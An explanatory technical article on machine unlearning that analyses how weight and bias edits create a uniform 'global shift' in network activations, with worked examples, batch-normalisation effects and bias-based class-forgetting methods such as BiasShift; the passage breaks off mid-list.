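# Preventing global shifts of activations when editing neural networks for unlearning

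## What is changed when a network is edited to forget?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen information or behaviour and keeps the rest. A person may ask a company to delete their data, a publisher may object to a model that recites its books, or a developer may not want a chatbot to explain how to build a biological weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would work, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so researchers edit the existing model instead. Part of such an edit can shift the numbers computed inside the network by the same amount for every input, including inputs unrelated to what the model should forget. Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, call this part the global shift.

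### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another. The vectors that a layer receives or produces for a particular input to the network are its activations. The most common kind of layer, the affine layer, computes Wx + b, where x is the incoming activation, W is a grid of numbers called the weight matrix, and b is a vector called the bias term.

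Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), and b is (0, 1). The input (3, 1) then gives (6, 3), and the input (1, 1) gives (2, 1). W's contribution depends on the input x, whereas b always adds 1 to the second number.

After the affine step, the network usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets W and b, whereas the activations exist only while an input passes through the network.

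A change in one layer's output passes to later operations, which can enlarge it. If an operation stretches distances by at most a factor L, a change of size d in its input changes its output by at most L × d. Miksa and colleagues point out that the operations after an affine layer in modern networks have such a factor as long as their inputs stay within bounds. Over several operations the factors multiply, so a small early change may not stay small.

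The effect of an edit is easiest to see in the last layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a vector of features, φ(x), and the last layer gives each class k the score w<sub>k</sub>·φ(x) + b<sub>k</sub>, where w<sub>k</sub> is that class's row of the weight matrix W. The model predicts the class with the highest score. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes b<sub>k</sub> as a baseline preference for the class, which is the same whatever the image.

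Language models and image generators contain many affine layers too. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores the candidates for the next one. The image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Their cross-attention layers bring in the text of the prompt, and people tend to edit these layers when they want to erase a concept.

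### What should go and what should stay

The forget set holds the examples whose influence the edit should remove, and the retain set holds the examples that the network should handle as before. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, and adds a hold-out set of similar examples that the model never saw. The forget set may contain scattered individual examples or, in what Zheng and colleagues call class-level unlearning, every example of one or more classes.

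An unlearned model is judged against the retraining reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The aim is to match this reference rather than to know as little as possible. For example, a model that never saw a certain novel may still guess that its hero survives, and an unlearned model should guess about as well. Exact unlearning reproduces the behaviour of the retrained model, and methods that take less computation count as approximate.

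Three benchmarks for language models come up repeatedly in this literature. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and trained models on them. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores the result on six criteria, including whether the model still recites text verbatim and how well the method copes with successive deletion requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and its published version has 3,668 of them.

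A reference model retrained without the material to be forgotten is easier to obtain for some of the three benchmarks than for others. TOFU's fictional authors appear only in its own dataset, so the reference model can be made by leaving a few of them out of a short round of extra training. WMDP applies to off-the-shelf models, which learned virology from a vast amount of text, and nobody is going to repeat that training without the dangerous parts. Evaluators can therefore only check that accuracy falls on the hazardous questions and holds on general ones.

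### Three ways to make the edit

Most unlearning is further training. Ordinary training works with a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is bad, and with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower that number. Gradient ascent reverses the sign. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, write its objective as −γ times the average loss on the forget set, where γ sets the strength, so that lowering the objective raises the loss on exactly those examples. The usual loss has no upper limit, and the procedure has no natural place to stop. Several variants try to tame it:

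- GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- Random labelling trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set.
- Negative preference optimization lowers the probability of the forget set while limiting how far the model may stray from its original state.
- RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first presented under the name CUT, works on activations directly: it pushes them in a chosen direction on hazardous text and holds them near their old values on harmless text.

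Whatever the objective, the product is a changed W, and often a changed b, in every layer that the researcher left free to move.

A closed-form edit computes a new weight matrix in one calculation. The editor picks a matrix, lists some input activations with the outputs they should now produce, lists others whose outputs should stay the same, and solves for the W that best fits both lists. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does this to the cross-attention matrices of image generators. *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a closely related idea, fact editing, as a forerunner of its own work. One such method, ROME, changes a single stored fact in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix to W, which responds to the input along only one direction.

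One can also leave the stored weights unchanged and add a vector v to a layer's output while the model runs, which gives Wx + b + v. Adding v for every input is equivalent to replacing b with b + v. If the program adds v only after checking that the input concerns the forbidden topic, the change is conditional, and its success depends on how accurate the check is. Zhang and colleagues note that methods that act while the model runs, such as special prompts, need less access to the model than weight editing does. Adding a vector is a partial exception because it requires access to the layer.

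### How researchers measure the result

The basic measures for classifiers are forget accuracy and retain accuracy, the shares of the forget and retain sets that the model still labels correctly. Some papers replace forget accuracy with unlearning accuracy, which is one minus forget accuracy. These measures miss changes in the model's scores that leave the label the same. For example, if an edit lowers the "dog" score of a dog photograph in the retain set from 8 to 6, and the next-highest score, for "wolf", stays at 5, retain accuracy doesn't change.

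Membership inference is guessing whether a given example was in the training data. A typical attack uses the loss, because models tend to have a low loss on examples they were trained on. Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways unlearning can fail this test. The loss on the forget set may stay too low (under-unlearning), or it may rise so far above normal that the examples stand out again (over-unlearning). They summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random forget-set example as more likely to be training data than a random hold-out example. Pure guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their privacy-leakage score is the unlearned model's AUC minus the retrained model's AUC, divided by the retrained model's AUC. The best score is zero, so the goal is to match the retrained model's AUC, not to make the AUC as low as possible.

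Extraction strength measures verbatim memory in language models. The tester gives the model a question plus the first k tokens of the true answer and finds the smallest k from which the model completes the answer exactly. For an answer of T tokens, the score is 1 − k/T. If the model needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, it scores 0.6. According to *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a score of 1 means that the model produces the whole answer word for word from the question alone. A successful edit lowers the score on the forget set and leaves it high on the retain set. TOFU also includes a metric called model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

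For image generators, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images using statistics of another network's representations of them, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and a higher score is better. FID reacts to any overall change in how the images look, as Miksa and colleagues observe, and does not show whether the change concerns the erased concept.

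Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable twelve measures for language models are, using 30 models that had trained on the target facts and 30 that had not. They then checked whether verdicts of "forgotten" held after rounding the weights to 4 bits and after a little retraining on the forget set. Extraction strength did best overall, separating the two groups with an AUC of 0.92 and scoring 0.79 for robustness, where 1 is ideal. Three of the four membership tests separated the groups equally well, but none of the four scored above 0.57 for robustness. These results come from one small model (one billion parameters) and one benchmark, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. Still, they are a reason to give extraction strength more weight when it disagrees with a membership test.

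The same paper also reports an edit that removed too much. On a scale where higher means less remembered, GradDiff scored 0.97 on TOFU, while the model retrained without the facts scored 0.31. GradDiff's privacy score was 0.003 out of 1 because the edit made the forgotten authors stand out.

### Why forgetting and keeping compete

Suppose the owner of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes wants to remove the class "cat". The edit should stop the classifier from labelling cat pictures "cat" and leave its results for dogs, lorries and ships unchanged. In practice, the edit also changes the scores of the other pictures, and some borderline ones change label.

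Sometimes it is far worse than that. Miksa and colleagues compare several methods for removing one class from a classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The figures for three of the simple ones, on the training images, are these:

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.72% | 96.47% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00% | 96.93% |
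| Gradient ascent | 0.00% | 0.56% |
| Random labels | 5.13% | 5.76% |
| Further training on retained classes | 20.58% | 96.95% |

Gradient ascent removed the class completely but reduced accuracy on the other classes to about chance. Further training on the retained classes did them no harm, but the model still recognised a fifth of the pictures it should have forgotten. Other methods in the same comparison did well on both counts, so collapse is avoidable, at least for one class in a classifier. Accuracy figures like these do not show whether the damage is a shift common to all inputs or of another kind. The retrained model scored 86.02% on test images of the other classes, about four points below the original, so preserving every retained output is a slightly different goal from imitating the retrained model.

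Forgetting competes with retention because one matrix, W, serves every input. Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, so their feature vectors point in partly the same directions, and a change to W that lowers the score of cat pictures also affects dog pictures. Miksa and colleagues therefore expect penalising a class to damage similar classes first. Maini and colleagues concluded from their first experiments on TOFU that learning and unlearning are entangled, and that it is hard to work on the forget set in isolation. They had expected something like this, so they test at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: on other invented authors, then real ones, then general facts.

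Sometimes the knowledge to be removed overlaps with the knowledge to be kept, and a more precisely targeted edit does not help much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do, and that removing knowledge of cyberattacks may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

The forget set specifies what to remove, but a loss computed on it contains no information about any other input. Adding retained examples to the training helps preserve the network's behavior on those examples and may help with similar ones. However, a language model should still handle nearly everything else anyone might type as it did before the edit, and no retain set includes more than a tiny fraction of those inputs.

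## Why does changing a bias term move the activations of every input?

A layer adds the same bias term b for every input, so changing b by Δb moves the layer's output by Δb whether the input is a photograph of a dog or a blank page. Part of the effect of a weight change can also be the same for all inputs, and a little algebra separates that part from the rest.

### The drift and its two parts

After the edit, an affine layer computes (W + ΔW)x + b + Δb instead of Wx + b. Subtracting the old output from the new one leaves the drift:

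drift(x) = ΔWx + Δb

Now pick a reference activation μ, such as the average activation over some set of inputs, and write x as μ + (x − μ). The drift becomes

drift(x) = (ΔWμ + Δb) + ΔW(x − μ)

The bracket ΔWμ + Δb is the global shift. It contains no x, so it is the same for every input. The remainder, ΔW(x − μ), depends on how the input differs from the reference μ. Miksa and colleagues take μ to be the mean activation of the forget set, and split the remainder further into the directions along which forget activations mostly vary and all other directions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) makes the same split for weight changes without a bias term, but its μ is an average over inputs not used in the training.

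Both choices are valid because the identity adds and subtracts the same μ, so it holds for any μ. The size of an edit's global shift therefore depends on which μ is chosen. Moving the reference from μ to ν changes the global shift by ΔW(ν − μ) and changes the remainder by the opposite amount. With μ = 0, the global shift is Δb. If a layer has a single output and ΔW isn't zero, some μ makes the global shift zero, but choosing that μ doesn't make the edit less harmful. Only a pure bias change, with ΔW = 0, has the same global shift at every reference.

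Any reported value for the global shift should therefore specify the set of inputs it refers to. If μ is the mean of a set, the remainder averages to zero over that set, so the global shift is the set's average drift. An editor would like this drift to be small when μ is the mean of the retained inputs, but may well want it to be large when μ is the mean of the forget set.

Using a set's own mean also lets one calculate what share of the movement is common to all inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that, with this mean, the average squared length of the change equals the squared length of the common part plus the average squared length of the remainder.

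Some analyses first subtract the mean, which leaves out the part that all inputs share. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) estimates which component of the weights serves the forget set and subtracts it. It finds the relevant directions from centred activations, meaning activations minus their mean. As the paper notes, its bounds therefore apply to centred inputs, and the response to the forget-set mean adds another term.

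### Why forgetting pushes the bias steadily one way

The gradients used in training explain why an unlearning edit so easily adds a common shift to the activations of all inputs. Let a layer's output be z = Wx + b, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, usually called the error. Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding output number rises.

Raising b slightly raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is g itself. Raising one weight raises z in proportion to the input number that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for W is g times x, or gxᵀ in matrix notation. For a batch of n examples the gradients add up:

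- for b: g₁ + … + gₙ
- for W: g₁x₁ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ

In ordinary training the errors have mixed signs. Cat pictures push the "cat" score up, other pictures push it down, and by the end of training the two sides roughly cancel (otherwise b would still be moving). Training on the forget set alone removes one side. If the forget set is the class "cat", every example now pushes the cat score down. Four examples with errors 1, −1, 1 and −1 give a bias gradient of 0, whereas four forget examples with an error of 1 each give 4. The next batch of cat pictures again gives a positive sum, so b keeps moving the same way. (In a classifier that turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, all the errors on the forgotten class's score have the same sign.)

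The effect on some other input x follows from the two sums. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η sets Δb to −η times the sum for b and ΔW to −η times the sum for W. Putting these into the drift gives

drift(x) = −η [g₁(x₁·x + 1) + … + gₙ(xₙ·x + 1)]

The product xᵢ·x comes from the weights, and the 1 comes from the bias. The product is large when the forget example's activation xᵢ points the same way as x. If x is at right angles to every forget activation, the weight change doesn't affect its output, but the bias change still does. If the layer's inputs have just passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, xᵢ·x can't be negative. If the errors also all have the same sign, the weight change moves the output for any other input in the same direction as the bias change, or not at all.

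Adding retained examples to the training helps, but only after the edit has begun to damage the model's performance on them. Until then, a retained example that the model already handles well has an error close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to either sum.

The optimiser also affects how fast the bias changes. Adam, a very common one, rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe its first step as changing every parameter by the same amount, with the gradient's sign setting only the direction. A bias gradient that is small but keeps the same sign can therefore change b as fast as the weights change.

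### One example, four edits

Take a layer with two inputs and one output. The forget mean is (3, 1) and the retain mean is (1, 3). The editor wants the output at the forget mean to fall by 4 and the output at the retain mean to stay where it is. Here are four edits that achieve the drop:

| Edit | ΔW | Δb | Drift at forget mean | Drift at retain mean | Length of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | (0, 0) | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
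| Weights along the forget mean | (−1.2, −0.4) | 0 | −4 | −2.4 | 1.26 |
| Weights and bias together | (−1, 1) | −2 | −4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Bias frozen, weights chosen to spare the retain mean | (−1.5, 0.5) | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1.58 |

Editing only the bias lowers the activation by 4 at both the forget mean and the retain mean, because the bias is added regardless of the input. If the bias is frozen, gradient descent on the activation at the forget mean changes the weights in the direction of that mean. This still lowers the activation at the retain mean by 2.4, because the two means point partly in the same direction.

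When weights and bias change together, ΔW alone would lower the output at the forget mean by 2 and raise it at the retain mean by 2. The bias change of −2 lowers both outputs by 2, which cancels the rise at the retain mean and adds to the drop at the forget mean. The last edit gets the same result at both means with the bias frozen, but it needs a larger weight change.

So freezing the biases is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent a global shift. The edit along the forget mean did harm without changing the bias, and the combined edit left the retain mean in place even though it changed the bias by half the wanted drop.

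The table also shows how much the global shift depends on the reference point. Its columns for Δb, the forget mean and the retain mean give the shift at zero, the forget mean and the retain mean, respectively. At the forget mean, which Miksa and colleagues use as the reference in their penalty, all four edits have a global shift of −4, but the harm to the retain mean ranges from 0 to 4.

An edit that causes no drift at the retain mean can still shift the activations of individual retained inputs. For an input at distance d from that mean, the drift can be up to d times the length of ΔW, which is 1.41d for the combined edit and 1.58d for the edit with the frozen bias. The combined edit therefore has the smaller worst-case drift, but it can still move some inputs more than the other edit does. A retained activation at (2, 4) doesn't move under the combined edit and moves by −1 with the bias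 frozen. One at (1, 5) moves by 2 under the combined edit and by 1 with the bias frozen.

Freezing the bias can even make the task impossible. Suppose the forget mean is (2, 6), twice the retain mean. With Δb = 0, the drift at the forget mean is always twice the drift at the retain mean, so the two can't be −4 and 0. If the bias may change, ΔW = (−0.4, −1.2) and Δb = 4 solve the problem. Here, raising the bias protects the retained inputs. If the two means were identical, no edit to this layer could separate them.

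Ordinary training on the forget set produces neither of the harmless edits. In the original example, suppose one gradient step on the forget mean updates both the weights and the bias, and is scaled to lower that mean by 4. The retain mean then falls by about 2.5, slightly more than with the bias frozen. A first Adam step, scaled the same way, changes the two weights and the bias by −0.8 each, and both means fall by 4.

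### What later layers do with a constant offset

An offset that is the same for every input when it leaves one layer often stops being the same a few operations later.

A ReLU turns a change in the bias into an offset that depends on the input. Suppose one output is 6, 3 and −2 before the ReLU for three different inputs, and an edit to the bias lowers all three values by 4. After the ReLU, the old values are 6, 3 and 0 and the new ones are 2, 0 and 0, so the changes are −4, −3 and 0. A large enough negative offset makes the output zero for every input, so later layers receive no information from it.

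Layer normalisation, which transformers use in one form or another, subtracts the mean of the numbers within a single activation and divides by their standard deviation. An offset that adds the same amount to every number therefore disappears. Other offsets survive, and their effect depends on the scale of the input. For example, normalisation turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2). If (3, 0, 0) is added to each beforehand, the small vector becomes (1.2, −1.2, 0), so its largest number is now in a different position, while the large vector hardly changes, becoming (−1.1, −0.1, 1.3). Many language models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so in those models even an offset equal in all coordinates affects the result.

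In the cross-attention layers of image generators, an offset changes the output if it comes from the value matrix but not if it comes from the key matrix. The key matrix helps determine how much weight each word of the prompt gets. An offset common to all keys adds the same number to every word's score, which leaves the weights unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores. The value matrix determines what each word contributes to the output. Since the weights sum to one, an offset common to all values shifts the weighted sum by the full offset.

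Transformers also have a residual stream: a running vector h to which each block adds its own output f(h), giving h + f(h). An offset c in the stream becomes

c + f(h + c) − f(h)

after the next block. The addition carries c forward unchanged, and the block's altered output comes on top. That second part depends on h, so it differs between inputs.

Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer and added it to the stream for every input at every position, while keeping all the original weights frozen. Over 17 tasks and 18 language models, mean accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, about the same as with LoRA (0.745), a standard method that trains a low-rank change to each weight matrix. Because the added vectors are the same for every question, the differences between answers must come from the frozen layers, and the offset only changes the activations those layers work on. The experiment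 was about teaching tasks, not unlearning, but it means that harm from a global shift need not look uniform, since the shift may change the answer to one retained question and leave the answer to another unchanged.

In the same paper, the common part accounted for 89% of the average squared change at the matrices that LoRA had altered, but 71% in the resulting activations. These figures are for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language.

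The Lipschitz bound introduced earlier limits the size of these changes. Miksa and colleagues bound the length of any input's drift by the sum of the lengths of its parts, so the global shift contributes at most its own length at the edited layer. Later operations can then multiply it by at most the product of their stretching factors. A ReLU has a factor of 1. A residual block has a factor of at most 1 plus the factor of f, because the stream itself passes through unchanged. The resulting limit can be very loose. Thirty blocks with a factor of 1.1 each allow an offset to grow about 17-fold, though the actual growth may be far smaller. The bound also limits only the length of the change, and even a short change can alter the predicted label, depending on its direction.

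### Shifts from batch-normalisation statistics

Image classifiers often use batch normalisation, which standardises each feature across a batch of examples. In training mode, it subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances. In evaluation mode, it uses these stored values, and a feature x becomes

a(x − m)/s + c

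where m is the stored mean, s the stored standard deviation, and a and c are ordinary trained parameters.

If an edit adds a constant to x in training mode, the batch mean rises by the same constant, so the offset cancels. In evaluation mode the stored mean does not change, so the offset passes through, multiplied by a/s. Because the offset cancels in training, a bias term just before batch normalisation is useless, and designers usually leave it out. Tang and colleagues mention that in ResNet-50, a common image classifier, only the final layer has a bias term. The original training had changed that bias so little that their rule for editing it shifted the class scores by less than 0.02.

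Changes in the stored statistics can also shift activations. If m changes by Δm, the output changes by −aΔm/s for every input, which has the same effect as changing the bias. Changing s rescales the feature, so the effect varies with the input. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released models, points out that the network uses these statistics for every prediction although no gradient step sets them. They can therefore change even when the trainable parameters are frozen.

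Class-level unlearning makes this likely, because each batch from the forget set contains only one class. If the network is in training mode, the running averages shift towards that class. In a common setting, each batch contributes a tenth of the new average, so the original statistics keep only 12% of their weight after 20 batches. In early runs of the method *PURGE* (2026) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy collapsed to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. The developers traced the collapse to these one-class batches and fixed it by switching batch normalisation to evaluation mode. Both the means and the variances moved, so the collapse doesn't isolate the effect of the constant part. The finding also came from debugging rather than a planned experiment, but the fix worked immediately, which leaves little doubt about the cause. According to *PURGE*, the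 same thing may happen to any method that trains on such batches, and papers rarely document it.

The statistics also complicate comparisons with the retrained reference model, whose statistics come from the retained data alone. An unlearned model may have kept the original model's statistics or accumulated new ones while its weights were changing. None of the releases that *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* measured documents how its statistics were obtained. Some of the gap between an unlearned model and its reference may therefore come from how the statistics were obtained.

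Tang and colleagues keep the original batch normalisation statistics instead of recomputing them after the edit. This avoids the collapse, but if an edit to an earlier layer raises a feature by 0.5 on average, the stored mean is 0.5 too low, and batch normalisation passes the shift on instead of removing it.

### A layer's own edit and the altered inputs it receives

So far the drift formula has compared two versions of a layer on the same input x. When an edit touches several layers, a later layer also receives a different input, x′. Its output then changes by

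W(x′ − x) + (ΔWx′ + Δb)

The term W(x′ − x) is the effect of the original weights on the altered input. The bracket is the effect of the layer's own edit. (One could also evaluate the layer's own edit at the old input x and move the difference, ΔW(x′ − x), to the other side. For small edits this makes little difference.)

If a layer's weight is edited from 2 to 2.1 and its input rises from 3 to 3.5, its output rises from 6 to 7.35. Of this 1.35 increase, 1 comes from the change in input (2 × 0.5) and 0.35 from the edit to the layer's own weight (0.1 × 3.5).

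Zhu and colleagues measured this split in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. They had trained it on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The training added a low-rank change to the weights of every linear layer. They then gave the original and trained models the same texts and compared the average activations in the residual stream. Only the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers add to that stream. Although training had changed these matrices too, more than 99% of the average shift came from their original weights acting on altered inputs.

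A second test is consistent with this explanation. The full update raised the model's accuracy on competition problems from 0.189 to 0.431. Applying only the changes to matrices that do not write into the stream raised accuracy to 0.343, while applying only the changes to matrices that do raised it to 0.250. Most of the gain therefore did not require changing any matrix that writes directly into the stream.

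None of this concerns unlearning. But Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a general property of small updates whose effects spread through a large network, which gives some reason to expect small unlearning edits spread over many layers to behave similarly. We can't assume the 99% figure holds for unlearning, because unlearning edits can be much larger and many change only a few layers. In the extreme case, Miksa and colleagues trained only the final layer in their Tiny-ImageNet experiment, so that layer's inputs stayed the same and all of the drift came from the edit to the layer itself.

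When a method edits many layers and controls each one separately, keeping ΔWμ + Δb small limits the shift that each layer's edit adds but not the shift that arrives from earlier layers. The mean μ also becomes outdated, because it was computed on the unedited network and edits to earlier layers change the mean of the layer's inputs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis. They compute their directions once, on the unedited network, and their bounds do not track the changes from layer to layer. They reduce the problem by editing only the last 8 to 18 layers, but they did not test whether recomputing the directions after each layer's edit would help.

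## Can a model seem to forget through a bias change alone?

The final layer of an image classifier has one bias entry per class, and lowering a single entry is enough to pass the usual tests of class-level unlearning. Zheng and colleagues did this to a ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the chosen class fell from 93.20% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly. Ordinary training also lowers the bias entry of any class missing from the data, but by much less.

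### Why the bias of an absent class keeps falling

The classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(z<sub>C</sub>))

For a picture of class y, the usual loss is −log p<sub>y</sub>, which equals −z<sub>y</sub> plus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The first term contributes −1 to the gradient for z<sub>k</sub> if k is the correct class, and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z<sub>k</sub>) divided by the sum, which is p<sub>k</sub>. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In any affine layer, the bias has the same gradient as the output it is added to, so b<sub>k</sub> has the same gradient as z<sub>k</sub>.

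Suppose a model with the classes cat, dog and ship gives a dog picture the probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The bias gradients are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. A step size of 0.1 therefore lowers the cat bias by 0.01, raises the dog bias by 0.03 and lowers the ship bias by 0.02. A ship picture with the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 then lowers the cat bias by another 0.01, lowers the dog bias by 0.02 and raises the ship bias by 0.03. After both pictures, the dog and ship biases are each up by 0.01 and the cat bias is down by 0.02.

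Only a cat picture can raise the cat bias. If the training data contains no cat pictures, every step lowers the bias by the step size times the probability that the model gives to "cat", so the steps shrink as that probability falls. This happens wherever training starts, both in a model retrained from scratch and in one that continues training on the retained classes. Zheng and colleagues removed cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and found lower biases for those three classes in both cases. They add that weight decay (a standard pull of all parameters towards zero), the choice of optimiser and the make-up of the batches can change how the biases move during training.

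The paper contrasts the bias with the weights w<sub>k</sub>, whose updates can be positive or negative depending on the features. This contrast is weaker for a ResNet-18, because its final features are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative. Training without cats therefore can't raise any of the cat weights either.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed how much a bias of this kind can matter in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small network to imitate a large one's probabilities on handwritten digits, leaving out every picture of a 3. The small network got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its bias for 3 was much too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 cut these errors to 14, so the network recognised 98.6% of the test 3s without ever having seen a 3 in training. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. The network had learned about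 3s indirectly, from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on other digits. A network retrained on plain labels doesn't get this information.

### BiasShift

BiasShift makes the change by hand. It subtracts a constant β from the bias of each forgotten class c,

b<sub>c</sub> ← b<sub>c</sub> − β

and leaves everything else alone. Zheng and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, to find out what the standard measures fail to catch, and not as a method anyone should use. Their test accuracies with ResNet-18 are:

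| Dataset | Classes removed | β | Forget accuracy, before → after | Retain accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15 | 93.20 → 0.00 | 95.53 → 96.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 15 | 92.70 → 0.00 | 96.20 → 97.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 25 | 76.00 → 0.00 | 76.49 → 76.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 20 | 70.33 → 0.00 | 77.41 → 77.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 10 | 52.00 → 0.00 | 65.18 → 65.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 15 | 52.66 → 0.00 | 65.06 → 65.42 |

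The paper gives two different sets of starting values for three CIFAR-100 classes. The ones here come from its main comparison. The edit for one CIFAR-10 class took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took 1,972 seconds. The retrained model's retain accuracy was 95.67%, lower than the edited model's.

Some invented scores show why the retained classes don't suffer. The order is cat, dog, ship, and β is 15:

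| Picture | Scores before | Scores after | Label, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 9, 6, 1 | −6, 6, 1 | cat → dog |
| A dog | 5, 8, 1 | −10, 8, 1 | dog → dog |
| A dog that looks like a cat | 7, 6, 1 | −8, 6, 1 | cat → dog |

If the model labeled a dog picture correctly, "dog" had the highest score, and lowering the cat score can't change that. If the model had mistaken the dog for a cat, the picture now gets the runner-up's label, which may be the right one. Lowering the score of a forgotten class therefore never creates mistakes on retained pictures and can correct some, and retain accuracy went up in all six rows. Forget accuracy reaches zero once β exceeds the largest lead that "cat" has over the runner-up on any cat picture. Raising a bias can create mistakes, as it did on other digits in the experiment with the missing 3s.

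An infinitely large β removes the class from the model's possible answers. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes this as a comparison method called logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity whenever the model runs. Over five single-class tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, masking gave a retain accuracy of 86.82%, higher than both the original model (84.80%) and the retrained one (85.96%).

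BiasShift is a very large, purely global shift. It doesn't harm retained accuracy because it lowers only the cat score, which never has to be high for a retained picture to be classified correctly.

Hidden layers have no coordinate reserved for cats. If an edit adds an offset v to the feature vector, the score of class k changes by w<sub>k</sub>·v, where w<sub>k</sub> is that class's row of the final layer. This change differs from class to class. Say the dog row is (2, 1), the wolf row is (1, 2), and a retained dog picture has the features (3, 2). The dog score is 8 and the wolf score is 7. An offset of (−2, 0), which is much smaller than β, turns the features into (1, 2). The dog score is now 4 and the wolf score is 5, so the model labels the picture a wolf.

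### What BiasShift leaves behind

The feature extractor and the cat row of the weight matrix are still the ones learned from the cat pictures, so anyone who can edit the model can recover the original classifier by adding 15 back to the cat bias.

Someone with only read access to the model can still tell which class its owner removed by comparing the ten class biases. In the original CIFAR-10 model, the bias of that class differed from the average of the others by about 0.03. After BiasShift, the difference is about 15. This matters if the removal is sensitive. For example, a face-recognition system may have one class per person, and the outlying bias would then identify the person who asked for deletion.

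An attacker can also identify the forgotten class without reading the final layer. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) describes an attack that sends probe inputs to the models from before and after the edit and infers the forgotten label from the difference in their outputs. Someone with a few pictures of every class doesn't need the old model, because they can see that the edited model never answers "cat". They would see the same in a model retrained without cat pictures that still had ten outputs. Hiding the bias therefore helps only against someone who can read the final layer but can't test the model on suitable pictures.

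### Two ways to keep the bias normal

Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that make a model forget a class without producing an outlying bias. Both freeze the feature extractor and train only the final layer.

Lower-bound hinge regularisation (LB-HR) trains on the retained classes and adds a penalty to the loss whenever a forgotten class's bias drops below a chosen floor b<sub>min</sub>:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ max(0, b<sub>min</sub> − b<sub>c</sub>)²

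The sum runs over the forgotten classes, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the bias is above the floor. Below the floor, the penalty raises b<sub>c</sub> by 2ηλ(b<sub>min</sub> − b<sub>c</sub>) at each step, where η is the step size, while the ordinary loss still lowers it by ηp<sub>c</sub>. For example, with η = 0.1, λ = 1 and a floor of −0.1, a bias of −0.5 with p<sub>c</sub> = 0.2 goes up by 0.08 and down by 0.02, ending at −0.44. The two changes cancel when the bias is p<sub>c</sub>/(2λ) below the floor, so with an average p<sub>c</sub> of 0.02 it would settle at −0.11. The penalty doesn't restrain the cat weights, which can keep falling.

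The two-stage bias gradient reversal mechanism (TS-BGRM) works as follows:

1. In the "destroy" stage, train briefly on the forget set with its correct labels, but reverse the sign of the gradient for the forgotten classes' biases. A cat picture with probability p for "cat" now lowers the cat bias by η(1 − p) instead of raising it. The retained biases fall too, each by η times its own class's probability.
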